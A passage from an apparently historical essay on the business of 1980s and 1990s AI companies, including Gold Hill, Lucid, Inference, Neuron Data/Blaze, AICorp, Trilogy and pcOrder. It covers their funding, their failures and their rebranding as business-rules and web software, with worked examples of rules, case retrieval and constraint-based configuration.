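Gold Hill is a useful test of Cooper's explanation because it sold cheap software for ordinary PCs from the start. Gerald Barber, who had a doctorate from MIT, founded the company with two university friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In April 1984 they released a $495 version of Lisp for the PC. By 1986 they had sold more than 6,000 copies, mostly for teaching and small expert systems. At full price, those sales would have brought in about $3 million over two years. Palladian may have earned at least that much in its best year.

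Carl Wolf, who became chief executive in 1985, later said that AI products were selling to people "who are very, very smart", and that a much larger market was people who were not. Gold Hill tried to reach more customers with GoldWorks, an expert system shell for the newer PCs. Tech Monitor's *Gold Hill Takes Workstation Expert System Tools into the MS-DOS World* suggested either that AI software had fallen far behind the hardware or that "specialised workstations were never really needed anyway."

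But cheap software for a common computer was not enough. The market for Lisp shrank, and a merger with the British AI company ExperTech fell through. Gold Hill had employed 85 people at its peak but only 21 by March 1990, when its venture investors pressed for further cuts and it laid off eleven. The investors may have asked for earlier cuts too, but these eleven jobs were only about 15% of the 75 lost since the peak, and weak demand had probably already caused most of the decline.

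The founders left, and a few employees bought the company. Under Celia Wolf, its former chief operating officer, it kept developing both products and began to make a profit. It was still in business in 1999.

### Lucid

Lucid, founded in 1984, sold Lisp for workstations and raised $15 million from eight venture firms over its lifetime. Sun, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and other manufacturers resold its software with their computers. As a result, Lucid needed few salespeople, but it also had little direct contact with the people who used its products. Its revenue peaked at about $5 million a year.

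When Lisp sales failed to grow as expected, the manufacturers lost interest and Lucid had to sell to customers directly. It decided to use its experience with Lisp tools to build Energize, programming tools for the more popular languages C and C++. In 1990 and 1991 Lucid raised another $5.4 million in venture capital for Energize. Gabriel (1991), in *Lisp*, still described the Lisp world as "in great shape", although he admitted that its members had not done as well as they could have.

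Energize went on sale in 1992. It sold reasonably well, but it was hard to install and took a long time to learn. In December 1993 the software company Borland offered between $3 million and $4.5 million for Lucid. Gabriel advised the board to accept, but it refused. The company ran out of money the following summer:

1. Lucid laid off engineers who were working on a Japanese version of Energize.
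2. Its Japanese distributor considered them essential and held back a payment.
3. Silicon Valley Bank became nervous about an overdue credit line of $450,000.
4. The venture investors refused to put in more money.
5. The managers considered splitting Lucid into a Lisp company and an Energize company, but found this too difficult.
6. Lucid sold its products in pieces. The British company Harlequin bought most of the Lisp rights, and ordinary creditors got about 20 cents on the dollar.

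Lucid still had several million dollars a year in revenue, so the refusal may look strange. Suppose it needed another $3 million and had an even chance of surviving, after which someone would buy it for $5 million, a year's revenue at its peak. On average the investors would get back less than they put in:

0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million

To triple their new money on average, the investors would need a sale price of $18 million. The $15 million they had already spent did not affect this choice, because they could not recover it by spending more.

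Survival would have been worth more to the employees, since they would also have kept their salaries. Phillips thinks Lucid might have lasted as a small private company with perhaps $1.5 million a year in revenue. Franz, a Lisp company in Berkeley, California, did survive that way.

Companies that avoided venture capital could lose their funding too. Applied Expert Systems, known as Apex, sold a financial planning program called PlanPower and relied on money from the insurer Travelers. When tax law changes ended tax shelters, Travelers withdrew. Apex's revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million "in a day", in Phillips's words.

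### How much money, and how many companies?

There seems to be no reliable yearly series for venture investment in AI companies, or for how many of them opened and closed. Phillips's company histories do give totals for six of them:

| Company | Venture funding |
|---|---|
| Symbolics | More than $70 million |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | About $40 million |
| Inference | About $30 million |
| Palladian | More than $20 million |
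| Lucid | $15 million |
| AICorp | $9 million by 1985 |
| Total | More than $184 million |

This total is a minimum, since it leaves out Gold Hill and dozens of other companies, though it includes some money from corporate shareholders, such as Texas Instruments' investment in LMI, and some that Inference raised after the bust. About 60% of the total went to the two computer makers rather than to the software companies.

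The sums were also small by venture capital standards. Even if the true total was five times as high, it would have been only about 3% of the $30 billion in venture capital outstanding in 1994. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a review of Newquist's *The Brain Makers*, called the episode "one of the 1980s' smaller speculative bubbles."

A widely repeated claim is that more than 300 AI companies had shut down, gone bankrupt or been acquired by the end of 1993. *Bust* (2024), a blog post, repeats it without a source. The number is at least possible. Peter Hart, who co-founded the expert system company Syntelligence, recalled in *Communications of the ACM* that new companies seemed to appear at the rate of one a week, which would produce 300 in almost six years. Wetlaufer's 1986 article put the total at about 600 AI companies, but the Commerce Department mentioned only dozens of vendors entering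 and leaving the market between 1988 and 1993.

The definition also groups Palladian, which closed, with Teknowledge, which merged and later recovered. Without a list of the 300 names, nobody can tell how many failed.

### The 1987 crash and the wider downturn

On 19 October 1987 the American stock market lost more than a fifth of its value. The number of IPOs dropped sharply afterwards, and total venture investment declined until the early 1990s. Venture funds had also been earning poorer returns, partly because so many were competing to invest in similar companies.

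A weak IPO market makes it harder to justify another round, because investors expect more for a longer wait. Suppose a fund put $5 million into a company in 1984 and wanted 30% a year. It would need about $14 million from an IPO in 1988:

$5 million × 1.3⁴ ≈ $14.3 million

If the IPO had to wait until 1991, the fund would need more than twice as much:

$5 million × 1.3⁷ ≈ $31.4 million

The AI companies' troubles began before the crash, though. Symbolics was losing money in 1986, Teknowledge was forecasting a loss by mid-1987, and Cooper left Palladian two months before the market fell.

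Accounts of sales after the crash differ. Jeffcoate (1988), of the market research firm Ovum, described 1987–88 as a "terrible period" for the expert systems business. But the head of IntelliCorp's British subsidiary told Tech Monitor that an "AI winter of 1987", when nobody wanted to buy, was followed by something of a boom in 1988. He was speaking for one vendor, and the British market may have differed from the American one, but his account does not fit the idea that the crash drove customers away.

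The recession of the early 1990s made matters worse for technology companies. *Dream of Striking It Rich Fading in Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported layoffs, more bankruptcies and tighter credit across the region's electronics industry. The Los Angeles Times (1991) also reported that Supercomputing Solutions, a four-year-old company, had spent all its operating capital after selling only one supercomputer. It had hoped for a Defense Department order that never came. Its story resembles that of the Lisp machine companies, although it was not labeled an AI company.

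The downturn may have prevented some rescues, but it is a weaker explanation for Lucid's failure. Lucid closed in 1994 after its investors refused to pay, even though the IPO market had recovered and the recession was over.

### DARPA's cuts

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme cost more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Much of this paid for chips and faster computers rather than AI software. Roland and Shiman wrote in their 2002 history of the programme, *Strategic Computing*, that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet." The agency moved its computing research towards high-performance numerical work.

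Figures for the AI part are less certain. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online course chapter, says that DARPA's spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, then fell to $3 million. It puts the whole AI and robotics budget below $31 million by 1989–90. These numbers need checking against the agency's budgets. If they are right, spending on expert systems fell 42% from its peak but ended only 17% below its 1986 level.

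A cut of $2.2 million was small compared with the vendors' revenue of roughly $100 million in 1988. Nobody seems to have measured the indirect effect, which could have been much larger because laboratories and contractors spent DARPA money on AI products.

DARPA was also still giving work to AI companies. According to Tech Monitor, it awarded Schank's company, Cognitive Systems, a three-year, $4.3 million contract in 1987, which led to a commercial case-based reasoning product called ReMind. The contract was worth about $1.4 million a year, more than a quarter of the $5.2 million that KubeDojo reports for all expert system work. It may have come from a different part of the budget, in which case the expert system figures leave out some of DARPA's payments to such companies.

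Phillips argues that the companies with the closest ties to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won the best early government deals, then found it hardest to switch to corporate customers. The argument fits Lucid, which sold mainly to research laboratories and DARPA projects. It doesn't fit Palladian, whose program was for business managers, or Gold Hill, whose PC customers were mostly in education or building small systems.

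### Who funded the bubble?

Haigh calls the boom a government-funded bubble but also describes a "wave of private investment". The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) supports his emphasis on public money. It says that AI's growth as a field depended largely on public investment, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. But this judgement is about research and does not settle who paid for the companies.

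Government money did reach many of these companies. Brian McCune said at the 2018 meeting of expert system pioneers that his company got a lot of its funding from DARPA and other federal agencies. *The Divided Mind* (1987), a press article about AI specialists in Silicon Valley, describes well-paid contract work on a system to read and route messages for the CIA. Chuck Williams of Inference told Phillips that government sponsorship had created an artificial market for expert system tools, which had driven the early success of all four leading vendors. Williams had reason to stress this, since his company had turned to corporate customers early.

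Haigh's description best fits the research, the training of the founders and much of the demand for Lisp machines. Private investors paid for most of the companies' expansion and took most of the losses when it failed. Palladian spent more than $20 million of venture money to reach revenue of perhaps $3 million a year, and there is little sign that government orders encouraged this spending. Continuing DARPA's programme would not have given Palladian's investors a profitable exit.

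The two kinds of money also affected each other. A venture investor who saw federal orders rising in 1985 could reasonably expect the market to grow, even if the orders came from laboratories that would never buy in large numbers. Lucid's founders told investors in their first business plan that DARPA intended to buy a lot of Lisp.

### The companies that still raised money

Larry Masinter, who worked on Lisp at Xerox, remembers a gradual decline with no single cataclysm. Money for AI-specific hardware and software dried up as people found other ways to solve their problems (Masinter, 2025, *What did the final weeks/months of the AI Winter look like*).

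Some of the money went to other kinds of AI. The Scientist's *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across the US*, apparently from the late 1980s, reported that dozens of small companies were forming to sell neural networks and were competing well for investment capital. Venture capitalists also backed GO, which Jerry Kaplan, one of Teknowledge's founders, started in 1987 to build a pen-operated computer. The computer relied on handwriting recognition and other AI methods. GO failed too, and Phillips says its founders and investors were so taken with the product that they neglected what customers needed.

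Expert system companies could also still find investors. AICorp went public in June 1990, and Inference raised $5.5 million in July 1991. In 1995 Apple invested in Cycorp, which Doug Lenat had founded to continue a decade-old project to give computers common sense. Carnegie Group and Inference went public the same year, and Gensym followed in 1996.

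## Inference, Neuron Data and AICorp: the same methods under other names

AICorp and Inference raised money in 1990 and 1991, after investors had given up on most expert system companies. Both companies and Neuron Data, a cheaper competitor, continued to sell rule-based software into the mid-1990s, but they kept changing what they called it. Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the idea behind expert systems "was rebranded as business logic during the 1990s." Another name for such products was business rules software, which keeps a company's decision rules separate from its other programs. Haigh's description fits Neuron Data well, but Inference and AICorp also changed what they sold.

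### AICorp: a share sale under the name of AI

Larry Harris, a former Dartmouth College professor, founded the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, or AICorp, in Massachusetts in 1975. Its first product, Intellect, let people question a company database in ordinary English. Intellect went on sale in 1980 for around $50,000, and Phillips reports that AICorp had sold more than 200 copies by 1984.

AICorp entered the shell market late, in the summer of 1988, with KBMS. Two insurers, an electricity company and the chemical manufacturer DuPont had helped pay for it and commented on the design. KBMS ran on IBM mainframes and could share data with the customer's other programs, which the early Lisp shells could not easily do.

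In June 1990, 18 months after the Boston Globe's article "AI Alley's Longest Winter", AICorp sold $21.4 million of shares to the public at a price that valued the company at $80 million. Having "AI" in its name did not prevent the sale, though nobody can know whether it lowered the price.

Two years later AICorp merged with Aion, whose shell competed directly with KBMS, and the combined company called itself Trinzic. In its announcement, which Phillips quotes, the company assigned Aion's shell to business process automation, the use of software to carry out a company's routine procedures. It still called both shells "knowledge base system products", a term from the 1980s. Merging rivals often choose a new name, so the new name is weak evidence that "artificial intelligence" had become a burden.

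Trinzic still sold Aion's shell when it became part of the software company Platinum Technology in 1995, but it had also moved into data warehousing, which brings a company's records together for analysis.

### Inference and the Authorizer's Assistant

Alex Jacobson and Chuck Williams founded Inference near Los Angeles in 1979. To build its shell, ART, they recruited programmers from Carnegie Mellon who knew the rule-based methods behind XCON. One of them, Brad Allen, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Brad Allen* (2018) that the team worked from early 1984 until August to have a demonstration ready for the AAAI convention in Austin. Speaking from memory, he says that sales of ART, training and early projects then brought in about $1 million a month. At $12 million a year, that would have been 16% of Phillips's figure for all expert system sales in 1985, a believable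 share for one of the four leading vendors.

Much of the demand came from federal agencies and their contractors. According to Allen, they wanted to buy "every version of everything" just to find out what it did, and the vendors mistook this for a lasting market.

ART's most unusual feature was hypothetical reasoning, which let a program explore several assumptions without mixing up their consequences. In the loan example, the program could work out separately what would follow if the applicant borrowed $30,000 or $20,000.

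Inference's best-known application was the Authorizer's Assistant, which helped American Express decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The company won the contract in 1986 and spent six months on the first prototype, which had 520 rules. The prototype ran on a Symbolics machine, but the staff who approved purchases used a mainframe. Allen said connecting the two took "a lot of baling wire and chewing gum and serial ports".

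Phillips reports that the gains in productivity alone gave American Express an internal rate of return of 45–67%. This is the yearly interest rate at which the savings from an investment would exactly repay its cost. Gary Flood, editor of the trade magazine Software Futures, later found a claim in the seller's publicity that the system saved at least $1.4 million a year. If savings of that size continued indefinitely, the two returns would imply these costs:

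$1.4 million ÷ 0.67 ≈ $2.1 million

$1.4 million ÷ 0.45 ≈ $3.1 million

Both figures favour the seller and may refer to different years, so this is only a rough guide. A shell at KEE's price of $60,000 would have been 2–3% of such a budget. Most of the rest would have paid for people, computers and the connection to the mainframe.

The system lasted much longer than most of those in Gill's survey. Williams told Flood in 1996 that American Express had used it continuously since Christmas 1988. It had grown by about 25% a year, from 1,000 rules for the green personal card to 5,000 for all the company's cards. It had also moved from the Symbolics machine to ordinary workstations from Sun and IBM.

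### CLIPS, NASA's copy of ART

Inference's first customer was NASA's Johnson Space Center, which used ART to build a system for controlling the space shuttle's ascent and descent. NASA wanted to run the system in Mission Control but could not use a Lisp machine there. Allen says it also objected to the licence fee. NASA's programmers therefore wrote their own software for running rules in ART's language and called it CLIPS. Phillips says NASA licensed CLIPS to industry fairly cheaply, while Allen remembers it as effectively open source.

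Inference did not want to fight an important customer, so, according to Allen, it turned NASA's code into a new version of ART. The market research firm INPUT described this version, ART-IM, as "essentially a new product". Its first release, in 1988, was written in C and ran on PCs, IBM mainframes and Digital's VAX computers. It needed 3 megabytes of memory, compared with 30–80 for the original, partly because Inference had left out hypothetical reasoning. "IM" stood for "Information Management", a term computing departments already knew.

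Senator traces ART back to OPS5, the rule language Digital used for XCON. The method had passed from a university laboratory into a commercial shell, then into CLIPS, a cheap government copy, and then into another commercial product. CLIPS also supports the view of the Oracle employees who had decided in an afternoon that they could build an inference engine themselves. Inference could still earn money from its engineers' experience, but it could not expect to charge $60,000 for software that a customer had copied and was distributing to others.

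### From rules to cases

Neuron Data put even more pressure on prices. In 1988 the Macintosh version of its shell cost $5,000, while KEE and a $100,000 Lisp machine together would have cost $160,000, or 32 times as much. Allen exaggerates in remembering the shell as "several orders of magnitude" cheaper than the software of 1984, but $5,000 was little enough that a department manager could probably approve the purchase without asking anyone.

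From 1988 to 1990, Inference's consulting unit brought in most of its revenue and all of its profit. Venture investors funded the company in at least eight rounds and changed its management several times. They replaced Jacobson with Peter Tierney, a sales executive from Oracle, in 1990 according to Tech Monitor or 1991 according to Phillips. Tierney's team tried to turn ART into a general tool for writing database programs. Phillips writes that the result was as powerful as the old ART but harder to use than PowerBuilder, a popular competitor.

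Allen wanted to avoid rules altogether because he had found that large sets of them were hard to control. The rules triggered one another in ways the programmer had not intended. Researchers associated with Schank were working on case-based reasoning, which Inference tried in a project to help NASA's programmers find and reuse old software. NASA lists the resulting product, CBR Express, as a spinoff of that project. Inference released it in 1990 or 1991 for help desks, which answer customers' questions by telephone.

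A printer manufacturer might store these three cases:

| Case | Problem | New cartridge? | Warning light on? | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blank pages | Yes | No | Remove the tape from the cartridge |
| B | Blank pages | No | Yes | Replace the empty cartridge |
| C | Creased pages | No | No | Replace the damp paper |

A simple retrieval program gives each case one point for every detail that matches the caller's problem:

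1. A customer calls to say that her printer produces blank pages. Cases A and B have one point each, and C has none.
2. The program shows the help-desk employee the questions that would separate A from B. He asks whether the customer has just changed the cartridge, and she says yes. A now has two points and B has one.
3. The warning light is off. A has three points, while B and C have one each.
4. The employee tells the customer to remove the tape.
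5. If no case had scored well, he would have passed the call to a specialist and stored the answer as a new case.

Real products compared descriptions in more complicated ways, but the example shows why cases were easier to maintain than rules. Adding a case adds a possible answer without changing the existing ones. In the loan example, by contrast, rule 4 applied to applications that rule 3 would have approved. The employee can also see several possible answers and ignore a bad one.

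The researchers had a more ambitious technology in mind, in which the program also adapts the old solution to the new problem. If a new printer had its tape on the other side of the cartridge, for example, the program would change the instructions. Senator notes that commercial applications often left this step out and only retrieved similar cases. Tech Monitor accurately called Inference's tools "case-based retrieval". Allen later said that it had really been a search problem, at a time when search engines were not yet common.

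Retrieval sold better than rules. Microsoft paid for exclusive use of the technology in Cairo, a planned version of Windows, though it never released the result. Inference went public in June 1995, and for two years it grew quickly:

| Year to January | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About $20 million | $1.0 million |
| 1996 | $29.4 million | $3.8 million |
| 1997 | $36.0 million | $2.4 million |

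Inference's revenue fell by 20% in the first nine months of the following year. Its marketing chief, Nobby Akiha, told Tech Monitor that the product was too specialised. Companies setting up a help desk needed software to record and track every call before anything else, and they bought it from larger competitors such as Remedy and Vantive. Inference's product only helped them find the answer, so they often put off that part of the project. Akiha also blamed poor sales methods and high staff turnover.

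### Brightware and the sale of Inference

In May 1995, a month before the IPO, Williams took ART and the consulting business into a separate company, Brightware. Tech Monitor reported that Inference's shareholders received a matching number of Brightware shares. The public could therefore buy shares in the help-desk business without also investing in the older AI tools.

Brightware's marketing director, John Knightly, told Flood that the reason for the move was that a single sales force had been trying to sell two very different products. Tools and consulting had been growing slowly, and at one point shrinking, but he said sales picked up almost as soon as Inference split its business into divisions. Knightly also said that in financial services the term AI had "very positive connotations". He was a salesman speaking about his own market, but he was not avoiding the term, as he might have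 if the move had been meant to hide the AI from new investors.

Brightware avoided the term "AI" in some product descriptions. In 1995 it sold the latest ART as an "object-oriented development environment", a fashionable term for programming tools. In August 1997 it released software that read customers' e-mails and web enquiries and replied automatically, for $95,000 a year. The software still used ART as its inference engine, alongside case retrieval, but Brightware sold it as a way to turn websites into round-the-clock sales staff. Williams nevertheless told Tech Monitor that packaged applications were the best way to exploit the company's "core technology competencies in AI".

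Investors put $3 million into Brightware in 1996 and another $11.5 million in October 1997. Firepond, a maker of sales software, completed its purchase of the company in February 2001. Digital Commerce 360 (2001) gives the price as $9 million in cash and 3 million Firepond shares, so the cash portion was less than the $14.5 million from those two investments. In its announcement, Firepond (2001) called Brightware a supplier of "eCustomer Assistance software".

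ART remained in use after Brightware ceased to be an independent company. A California firm called MindBox sold it to mortgage lenders, and in December 2003 Inside Mortgage Finance's *Countrywide Enlists MindBox For Loan Decision Support* reported that the lender Countrywide was extending the "decision engine" to every branch. The term "artificial intelligence" was also being applied again to this descendant of the 1984 shell. National Mortgage News' *MindBox hits bulls eye with AI* reported that another customer, United Mortgage Lenders, chose MindBox's software with "artificial intelligence as the differentiator".

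Inference Corporation (2000) reported on 31 May 2000 that it had agreed on 16 March to a takeover by eGain, which sold customer service software, and that shareholders would vote on 26 June. This confirms Allen's date of 2000 for the sale rather than Senator's 1999.

KMWorld's *eGain acquires Inference* puts the value of the deal at about $78.6 million. Inference had just lost $3.9 million in a quarter on revenue of $6.0 million, so the price was more than three times its annual sales at that rate. eGain was paying in its own shares, which it valued at their average price over the 20 trading days to 15 March 2000, almost exactly at the peak of the dot-com boom.

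By then Inference called its products "k-Commerce" and said it provided personalised sales, service and support over the web. AI-CBR, a website for researchers, called the same products the most successful case-based reasoning software to date. eGain's entry in a trade hall of fame, published by KMWorld (2011), described Inference as a pioneer of knowledge management.

### Neuron Data becomes Blaze Software

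Neuron Data later became Blaze Software but stayed closer to its original method. Patrick Perez, who had helped launch the Macintosh in Europe, founded the company with two AI programmers, Jean-Marie Chauvet and Alain Rappaport. They showed a prototype shell to Apple, where many people liked it, but Steve Jobs turned it down. Phillips dates the company to 1984. Blaze Software's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2000), filed before its public offering, gives 1985 as the year of incorporation and December 1986 for its first product, Nexpert.

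The registration statement calls Nexpert a "rules-based expert system" tool. The founders wrote it in C so they could move it from the Macintosh to PCs, Unix workstations and mainframes. Other vendors laughed at an expert system for the Macintosh, but Neuron Data eventually had more than ten thousand licensees. A press release for the 1988 version, which connected to Oracle and other databases, advertised its "open architecture, unlike Lisp artificial intelligence systems." The company was already setting itself apart from its AI competitors, though it objected to Lisp rather than to AI.

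In 1991 Neuron Data added a tool for designing other programs' screens, which became a large part of its business. It returned to rules in June 1997 with a version for Java, a language popular for internet software. Tech Monitor reported in January 1998 that investors who had put in $6 million in 1996 were adding $9 million. The product, then called Elements Advisor, let developers change a program's "business rules". In August 1999 the company became Blaze Software and the product Blaze Advisor.

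According to the registration statement, the product's technology for writing and processing rules came from research and development for Blaze Expert, as Nexpert was by then called.

In 1999 Tech Monitor repeated the company's claim that its web personalisation business had grown from nothing to $16 million in under two years. The audited accounts show total revenue of only $9.1 million for the year to March 1999, including sales of the old product. Adding the next six months brings the total to $16.2 million, so the company may have been quoting eighteen months of revenue.

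Most of Blaze's revenue growth came from services. Between the fiscal years ending in March 1997 and March 1999, licence revenue rose from $3.3 million to $3.7 million, while services and maintenance revenue rose from $0.3 million to $5.3 million, or 59% of total revenue. Most of the last year's increase came from one customer that needed on-site help, training and maintenance for Blaze Expert. Blaze lost $5.6 million that year. Like Teknowledge before its own IPO, it earned at least half its revenue from services while presenting itself as a software company.

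Investors were still eager to buy when Blaze went public in March 2000. Plotkin reported in *Blaze IPO Is a Flaming Success* that the company sold 4 million shares at $16, above the planned range of $12–14, and that trading opened at $35. The sale raised $64 million before fees, about seven times Blaze's revenue for the year to March 1999.

Blaze was independent only briefly. Its audited accounts for December 2000 already refer to a parent company. By 2003 the product belonged to Fair Isaac, known for its credit scores, and ADTmag's *New trails for Blaze Advisor 5.0* (2003) described it as "business rules management software".

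### The loan rules as business rules

A bank that bought software like Blaze Advisor in 2000 could have rewritten the four loan rules from the first section like this:

| Rule | What a manager can change | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| If monthly debt payments, including the new loan, are below the debt limit, the debt is affordable | Debt limit: 40% of income | Web form, loan database |
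| If the applicant has held her job long enough and has missed no recent payment, she is reliable | Both periods: two years | Web form, payment database |
| If the debt is affordable, the applicant is reliable and the loan is within the approval limit, approve it | Approval limit: $20,000 | Web form |
| If the debt is affordable, the applicant is reliable and the loan is above the approval limit, send it to a senior officer | The same approval limit | Web form |

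Suppose the same applicant asks for $30,000 on the bank's website:

1. She enters her income, her job history and the loan she wants. The program finds her existing debts and payment record in the bank's databases.
2. Her payments would come to 32% of her income, so the debt is affordable. She has held her job for six years and missed no payments, so she is reliable.
3. The loan is above the approval limit, so it goes to a senior officer.
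4. The program records this decision in the loan database, and the website tells her that someone will call.

The result and the basic method are the same as in the 1980s version, with the rules kept separate from the engine. Blaze's engine could chain forward or backward. It also saved time by testing a condition only once if it appeared in several rules, as "the debt is affordable" does here.

The last two rules now both include the approval limit, so they can never match at the same time, and the outcome no longer depends on how the engine chooses between them. The improvement is in the rules, not the software, since a knowledge engineer could have written them this way in 1985.

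The database links were a larger change. Blaze Advisor included tools for connecting its rules to databases, web forms and older systems, so customers had less need for the special connecting programs of the 1980s.

Editing had also become simpler, but someone still had to understand the rules as a whole. To approve larger loans automatically, a manager could raise the limit to $35,000 on a form, and the server would start using it without interrupting the website. The same applicant would then get immediate approval. But if the manager instead lowered the debt limit to 30%, her debt would no longer count as affordable, no rule would cover her case, and the program would reach no decision.

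Finally, the sellers' claims differed. An expert system was supposed to reproduce the judgement of the bank's best loan officer, while Blaze defined business rules as a company's own "policies, practices and procedures". The bank could set its debt limit at 40% without asking whether an expert would agree. It probably already had many such rules in its manuals, so it had less knowledge to extract from specialists.

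Programs sold with narrower claims were not always simpler. Blaze's registration statement describes how the insurer Prudential used Advisor to help its agents find the right forms for each annuity customer, a task that had previously required asking a specialist at a call centre. A vendor in 1985 would have called this an expert system. Another insurer, GEICO, used Advisor on its website to ask drivers only the questions relevant to them, much as backward chaining does.

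Blaze also employed consultants who studied a customer's problems and turned its policies into rules. It called this professional services, but the work was close to what knowledge engineers had done. The company said most of its customers used these services, so experts were still needed even though the rules were easier to edit.

### How much was only a new name?

The sellers' own descriptions changed every few years:

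| Date | Product | How the seller described it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | ART | An automated reasoning tool, advertised as artificial intelligence |
| 1988 | ART-IM | A reasoning tool for information management |
| 1988 | Nexpert Object | An open system, "unlike Lisp artificial intelligence systems" |
| 1992 | KBMS and Aion's shell | Knowledge base systems, Aion's for business process automation |
| 1995 | ART*Enterprise | An object-oriented development environment |
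| 1997 | Brightware | Sales software for websites |
| 2000 | Blaze Advisor | Infrastructure for personalised online business |
| 2000 | k-Commerce | Sales and support software for the web |

Blaze Advisor is the clearest case of renaming, because its rule technology came directly from Nexpert. But it also had better database links, simpler editing and a web version, which addressed some of the main reasons companies had struggled to use the early shells.

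Inference, by contrast, kept a name taken from AI while its main product changed from a rule engine to a retrieval program for help desks. Its revenue of $36 million is therefore weak evidence of how well rule-based software could sell in the 1990s. Brightware's revenue is better evidence. The company claimed just over $10 million in 1996, about what ART had earned in its first year if Allen's figure is right.

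These companies seem to have chosen their words mostly to suit their buyers. Embarrassment about AI cannot explain most of the changes. Neuron Data promoted screen design tools, then development tools, then business rules, then web personalisation, and only its first move was away from anything called AI. The terms "object-oriented" and "k-Commerce" were attempts to attract customers who had money for programming tools or online sales. Brightware kept talking about AI to banks because it thought the term helped there.

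## Trilogy, i2 and other companies with AI roots in the dot-com boom

Blaze and Inference had survived the 1980s. Several younger companies also brought methods or people from AI laboratories into the dot-com boom, and investors valued at least three of them at more than $1 billion. Most sold software for one business task, such as configuring an order, planning a factory or spotting a stolen credit card.

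### Trilogy

Joe Liemandt learned about AI at Stanford from Feigenbaum and others, and decided that corporate sales departments used it far too little. In 1990 he and four fellow students founded Trilogy. According to Phillips, they combined rules, constraints and object-oriented programming to build a general version of XCON that sales staff at any manufacturer could use to assemble orders.

Trilogy moved to Austin, Texas, in 1991 and hired David Franke from MCC, a research consortium there. Franke's reputation helped it win its first major deal, worth $3.5 million, for software and support at Hewlett-Packard. That was as much as 58 copies of KEE would have cost. Boeing, Silicon Graphics and Alcatel soon signed up too. In 1999 Trilogy was still private and had more than 800 employees.

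Phillips thinks Trilogy avoided several mistakes of the shell vendors. By 1990 ordinary computers were fast and cheap enough for the job. Trilogy wrote its software in C++ from the start, focused first on the computer industry, and delivered a product that already contained a fair amount of knowledge.

Trilogy also did a lot of consulting, which had held back Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. It may have held Trilogy back less because Trilogy could reuse more of the work. The rules an engineer wrote for one insurer's claims were of little use to an oil company, but many computer makers bought the same disks and processors.

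### How constraints configure a computer

A constraint is a condition that the finished order has to meet. Suppose a basic computer costs $1,000 and the customer can change four parts:

| Part | Standard | Alternative | Extra price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Small | Large | $80 |
| Disks | One, using 20 watts | Two, using 40 watts | $150 |
| Graphics card | Basic, using 20 watts | Fast, using 60 watts | $250 |
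| Power supply | 150 watts | 250 watts | $40 |

The rest of the machine uses 90 watts. There are 16 possible combinations and four constraints:

- The small case holds only one disk.
- The 250-watt power supply fits only in the large case.
- The power supply must provide at least as much power as the parts use.
- The price must stay within the customer's budget of $1,500.

The program removes options as the customer makes her choices:

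1. She picks the fast graphics card. Even with one disk the machine now needs 170 watts, so the program removes the 150-watt power supply.
2. The 250-watt supply needs the large case, so the small case goes too.
3. With one disk, the computer costs $1,370. A second disk would bring it to $1,520, so the program removes that option.
4. Only one of the 16 combinations is left.

If she insists on two disks, the program can show her which constraints conflict. She can spend another $20 or go back to the basic card. With the basic card and two disks, the computer needs exactly 150 watts and costs $1,230.

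The same constraints work if the customer starts with the small case. The program then removes the second disk, the larger power supply and finally the fast card. XCON's rules generally ran in one direction, from a missing part to the part that had to be added. A system with only rules of that kind would need extra rules to handle this customer.

When a new graphics card comes out, staff enter its price and power consumption without changing the constraints. But if the card is too long for the small case, someone has to notice and add a constraint. Constraints reduce the maintenance that was a problem with XCON, but product experts are still needed.

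Commercial programs differed in how they handled conflicts. In an example from a patent, *Methods and systems for user interfaces and constraint handling configurations software*, a customer wants to pay between $10,000 and $20,000, in steps of $500, and a red flag appears beside the data that breaks this constraint. Software from Calico, one of Trilogy's competitors, put a red mark on a tab on the screen. According to IndustryWeek's *Calico Technology*, users could choose an invalid combination on purpose to find out which earlier choice caused the conflict.

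### The rise and fall of pcOrder

Trilogy's subsidiary pcOrder applied this technology to a single industry, computers. Manufacturers, dealers and customers used it to buy and sell computers over the internet, and it used AI methods to work out configurations and prices. Internet News' *E-commerce Aspirants On Deck* dates pcOrder's separation from Trilogy to 1993. The venture firm NEA lists 1998 as the year it first invested in pcOrder.

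Tech Monitor reported that pcOrder lost $980,000 on revenue of $9.6 million in the first half of 1998. For the whole year it lost $9.6 million on $21.7 million, so about $8.6 million of the loss came in the second half. Its bankers nevertheless raised the price of its early 1999 IPO from $11–13 a share to $21. Tech Monitor reported that the shares closed at $47.125 on the first day.

The company sold 2.2 million shares and raised about $46 million before fees. By the end of the day, investors who had bought at the offering price were ahead by more than that:

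2.2 million × ($47.125 − $21) ≈ $57 million

By May, pcOrder was worth over $1 billion, more than 46 times its 1998 revenue.

The shares began to slide in February 2000, when the computer distributor Ingram Micro, a longtime customer, signed a deal that investors thought would take business from pcOrder. A press report from that October, *Trilogy to rescue spinoff pcOrder*, says company officials denied that it ever did. Liemandt blamed some of the losses on the disappearance of online retailers that had been customers. Neither explanation involves a failure of the configuration software.

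Trilogy then bought back the 37.5% of pcOrder it did not own for $40 million, or $6.375 a share according to Internet News' *Today's Deals*. That price valued the whole company at about $107 million, including its $78 million in cash and equivalents. The business itself was therefore valued at only about $29 million, or 1.3 times its 1998 revenue.

Trilogy could pay for the purchase with pcOrder's cash and still have about $38 million left. It did worse with CarOrder.com, a 1999 spinoff in which it invested at least $75 million.

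### i2 Technologies

Sanjiv Sidhu, who founded i2, came from Texas Instruments, which had invested heavily in the first AI boom. He joined in 1984 and, according to the company history *i2 Technologies Inc*, asked for a transfer to its AI laboratory in Dallas. There he wrote software that helped production planners account for a factory's real limits. According to MHL News' *Q&A Closing the Loop*, he and a colleague, Ken Sharma, started i2 in Sidhu's apartment in 1988. They first called it Intellection.

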